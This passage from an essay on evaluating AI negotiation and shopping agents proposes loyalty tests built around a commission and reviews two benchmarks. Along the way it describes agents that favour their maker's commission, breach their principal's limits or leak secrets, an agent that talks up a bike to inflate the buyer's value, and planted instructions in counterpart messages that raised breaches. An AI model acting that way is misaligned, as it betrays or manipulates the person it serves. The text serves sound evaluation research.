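| The best feasible deal | $35 |

The agent beats people by $4 but beats a simple rule by only $2. The last row uses the sellers' own reservation prices, which researchers can measure in the laboratory by running the mechanism in reverse, so $35 is an upper limit rather than a fair target.

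The comparison with a human is the expensive one, and many researchers leave it out. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific problems, applies the checklist by Zhu and colleagues to itself and identifies its own lack of a human baseline as its main gap. For a shopping agent, researchers should also record how long the person took, since saving the user effort is also a benefit.

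#### Whom the agent should face

Some sellers should be people who own the goods and keep the money from a sale, so they have a reason to hold out for a good price. Others can be scripts or AI agents. The laboratory should assign sellers at random and publish results for each kind of seller.

It should then report separate figures for the principal's gain, broken limits, preference fit and effects on others. Bean and colleagues recommend this for any ability that has several parts. Preference fit needs its own figure even when the laboratory has measured values in dollars, because those values contain errors and a buyer can say directly which bike she would have picked.

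### A test of loyalty

So far, nobody on the agent's side has a reason to want a worse deal for the principal. In practice, the agent's developer might earn commissions from certain shops, a platform might sell its own products, or a seller might pay for recommendations. A loyalty test creates one of these conflicts and checks whether the principal's deals get worse.

Suppose two shops sell the same bike, one for $75 and the other for $85. In half of the trials, the agent's instructions include a note that the more expensive shop pays the agent's maker a commission. In the other half, neither shop pays one. Two hypothetical agents show why the test needs both halves.

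| Agent | Buys the $85 bike without a commission | Buys the $85 bike with a commission | Average loss with a commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 30% | $3 |
| Biased | 0% | 30% | $3 |

With the commission in place, both agents cost their principals the same amount. Only the other trials show that the first agent is bad at comparing prices and the second favors its maker. Better price comparison would fix the first agent but not the second, which already finds the cheaper bike when there is no commission.

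A score for loyalty can't replace one for competence, though. If the biased agent loses $3 to commissions but bargains $10 more off the price than the careless one, the principal is still better off with the biased agent. Some buyers might also let an agent take a commission in exchange for free service, so the laboratory should record whether the agent told its principal about the payment.

Similar trials can test the other conflicts. The platform might profit from the more expensive bike, or the seller might offer the agent's maker a payment during the negotiation. The laboratory should switch which shop pays, so that a general preference for one shop isn't mistaken for disloyalty.

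Bias from training is harder to find because the instructions may never mention a payment. Researchers could swap the shop names on two identical offers and see whether the agent's choice changes with the name. An agent might have good reason to prefer a well-known shop, so researchers should run the same test on agents from other companies. If only the agent whose maker owns the shop prefers it, bias is a more likely explanation than the shop's reputation.

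A further check, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is whether measures of the same ability agree with one another and can be distinguished from measures of other abilities. If the commission and platform tests rank agents very differently, they may not be measuring a single trait called loyalty. If both rank agents the same way a haggling test does, they are probably measuring haggling skill.

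### Checking whether a simulation predicts the results

Once the laboratory has results with people, it can run the same agents in a simulation and compare the two rankings. Three agents can finish in six orders (3 × 2 × 1), so a simulated ranking with no connection to the human one would match it one time in six. With four agents, the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120.

If two of the five agents are almost equally good, a few lucky deals could swap their ranks, so a perfect match is a demanding standard. The laboratory should therefore also check whether the simulation predicts how far apart the agents are in dollars, which requires enough human data to measure those differences.

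It can reduce the noise by giving both agents the same requests with similar sellers and comparing their gains request by request. Suppose it wants to detect an average difference of $2, and the differences have a standard deviation of $10. The number of pairs it needs is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 2² = 196

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means the study would detect a true $2 difference four times out of five. Detecting a $1 difference would take 784 pairs, while a $5 difference would take about 32. The $10 standard deviation is an assumption, and a laboratory would estimate it from a small pilot.

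A simulation could also match human results only because researchers adjusted it to fit them. To guard against this, they should choose its settings using results from some agents, then test its predictions on other agents without changing those settings. They would need to repeat the check as new models come out, since a simulated seller that predicted how people treat one agent may not predict how they treat an agent with a different style.

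### Two recent proposals

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench and the Economic Alignment Score, introduced in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), both measure more than the number of deals, but neither comes close to the full design.

| Feature of the design | SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Economic Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real principals | No | No |
| Human counterparts | No | No |
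| Principal's gain | Reported separately | Profit is a quarter of the score |
| Principal's limits | Yes | No |
| Preference fit | No | No |
| Effects on others | No | Yes |
| Someone on the agent's side profits from a worse deal | No | No |
| Check against results with people | No | No |

#### SovereignNegotiation-Bench

Liu turns five duties that a human agent owes a principal under US agency law into checks that software can carry out. Three of them count toward the main score, faithful success. The agent must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, must get approval when its instructions require it, and must keep the principal's secrets. It must also reach a deal when an acceptable one exists and walk away when none does. The other two duties, candor and diligence, have separate measures.

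The 1,764 scenarios consist of 252 situations, such as a refund dispute or a bicycle sale, each with seven versions of the counterpart's tactics. In four versions, the counterpart makes the same concessions as in the cooperative version and only its language changes. This lets Liu measure the effect of the language alone. Instructions planted in the counterpart's messages, for example, raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points.

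Across 17 open-weight models, the rate of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, with Gemma-4-26B-A4B the highest. A careful rule-based agent scored 92%, so most of the scenarios were solvable. An agent that accepted the first offer scored 0%, and one that never conceded scored 13%. A similar check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one of the three duties.

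Faithful success is a poor measure of how good a price the agent got. If a seller's lowest acceptable price is $60, an agent that gets $61 can succeed just as fully as one that gets $90. Gemma-4-26B-A4B won only 32% of the gain available to a faithful agent, compared with 70% for the careful rule. Liu also reports these figures, which a principal should read alongside the main score.

The benchmark's loyalty measure counts deals worse than the principal's limit, but nobody on the agent's side benefits from those deals, so it also doesn't test loyalty in the sense of the commission experiment. The two highest rates, 26% and 13%, came from the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, which suggests that simple mistakes were responsible, although Liu found no statistically significant trend with size.

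It is unknown whether the results would carry over to real negotiations, because the principals and counterparts are scripted and Liu tested no proprietary frontier models. The models with optional extended reasoning ran with it off, so they might do better in normal use.

#### The Economic Alignment Score

Karten and colleagues ask whether agents keep a market healthy. In one simulated market, five AI-run firms sell the same good to 50 scripted consumers for a year. In the other, 12 buyers choose among used cars from 12 sellers, some of which are false identities that a single fraudster controls. The score averages four parts:

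- stability = (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility)
- integrity = fraud detection rate × (1 − share of deceptive purchases)
- welfare = market survival rate
- profitability = the agent's profit

The "welfare" part of the score doesn't measure what buyers gain. Karten and colleagues calculate buyers' surplus in the car market but leave it out. If market survival means the share of firms still trading, the welfare part also repeats much of what the bankruptcy rate measures.

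An agent could score well while doing little for its principal. An agent with the best results on the first three parts and no profit would score 0.75, higher than 19 of the 20 models tested. The highest score, 0.79, went to a version of Qwen 3.5 9B that the researchers had trained in the same two markets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38.

Serving buyers well can also lower the score. When every consumer compared all five shops and bought from the cheapest, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt, even when all five had instructions to keep their prices above cost. A shopping agent that compares more shops is doing what its principal wants, but in this market it would lower the stability part of the score. A regulator might still care about the bankruptcies.

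### What a single score hides

Gain, obedience and loyalty are different things, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another. Combining them into a single score is convenient for a shopper who may not want to read 80 numbers to choose between 20 agents, and for a developer who needs to decide whether a new version is better. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures can help when no single one is adequate, but they are referring to measures of the same thing.

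In Liu's test, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B had almost the same rate of faithful success, at 21% and 22%. But gpt-oss-20b reached a deal in only 29% of negotiations and revealed sensitive facts in 8%, while Qwen3.5-4B reached a deal in 55% and revealed sensitive facts in 33%. Someone negotiating a medical bill might prefer gpt-oss-20b, while someone selling a bike might prefer Qwen3.5-4B.

The Economic Alignment Score has a further problem because it divides each part by the best result among the tested agents. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can change the existing scores. It can also reverse the order of two agents whose behavior hasn't changed, as in this invented example with two equally weighted parts:

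| Agent | Profit | Market health | Score before C joins | Score after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | $60 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C | $200 | 0.1 | – | 0.56 |

C comes last, but its high profit makes A's advantage over B count for half as much as before.

An evaluator who wants to help people choose between agents can instead publish the break-even point, as with the cost of a day's delay for the desk. Suppose one agent gains its principal $30 per task but breaks a limit in 8% of tasks, while another gains $24 and breaks a limit in 1%. The first agent is better for a principal who loses less than about $86 per breach ($6 ÷ 0.07).

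### Cost, privacy and changes of mind

A study of five agents with 196 requests each would need 980 negotiations. At $15 per negotiation in payments to participants, it would cost $14,700, excluding the cost of any goods. That would give enough data to compare any two agents, but the full ranking could still be wrong. Running all 17 of Liu's models through the 1,435 scenarios in the main test took 24,395 negotiations, which would cost about $366,000 at the same rate.

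Tests with people therefore can't replace simulations for routine use. A developer could use a simulation to find obvious failures across thousands of cases, then test a few promising agents with people. A laboratory with less money could study one kind of product and two agents, and limit its claims accordingly.

Privacy is a problem because a realistic test needs participants' real budgets and tastes. The laboratory can reduce the risk by asking only about the goods on offer and by giving developers scores without the underlying answers. To test whether agents keep secrets, it can use invented account numbers and diagnoses, as Liu does. Zhu and colleagues encourage developers to publish their data so that others can check the results, but publishing these data would expose participants and let future models train on the answers. An independent auditor with access to the private data could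 recalculate the scores instead.

Principals may also change their minds during a trade. Suppose a buyer values the bike at $100, then at only $70 after seeing a photograph of a scratch. If her agent had already paid $75, she has lost $5, but the agent made a good decision given what it knew. If the agent had received a new limit of $70 before the purchase, the same deal would break her instructions. The laboratory should therefore record when each message arrived and judge obedience by the latest limit the agent had received. In Liu's test, the scripted principal tightened the limit partway through some negotiations, and 13% of the agreements reached after the change satisfied only the old limit.

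Deciding which value to use when calculating her gain is harder, because the agent may have changed it. An agent that tells her a $75 bike is a rare classic could raise her stated value from $80 to $120 without getting her a better bike or a lower price. A laboratory that measured her value only afterwards would credit the agent with $45 instead of $5. The laboratory could measure her value both before and after the trade and ask independent experts whether what the agent told her was true. If the bike really is a rare classic, the agent has taught her something useful, and the higher figure may be the better measure of her gain.
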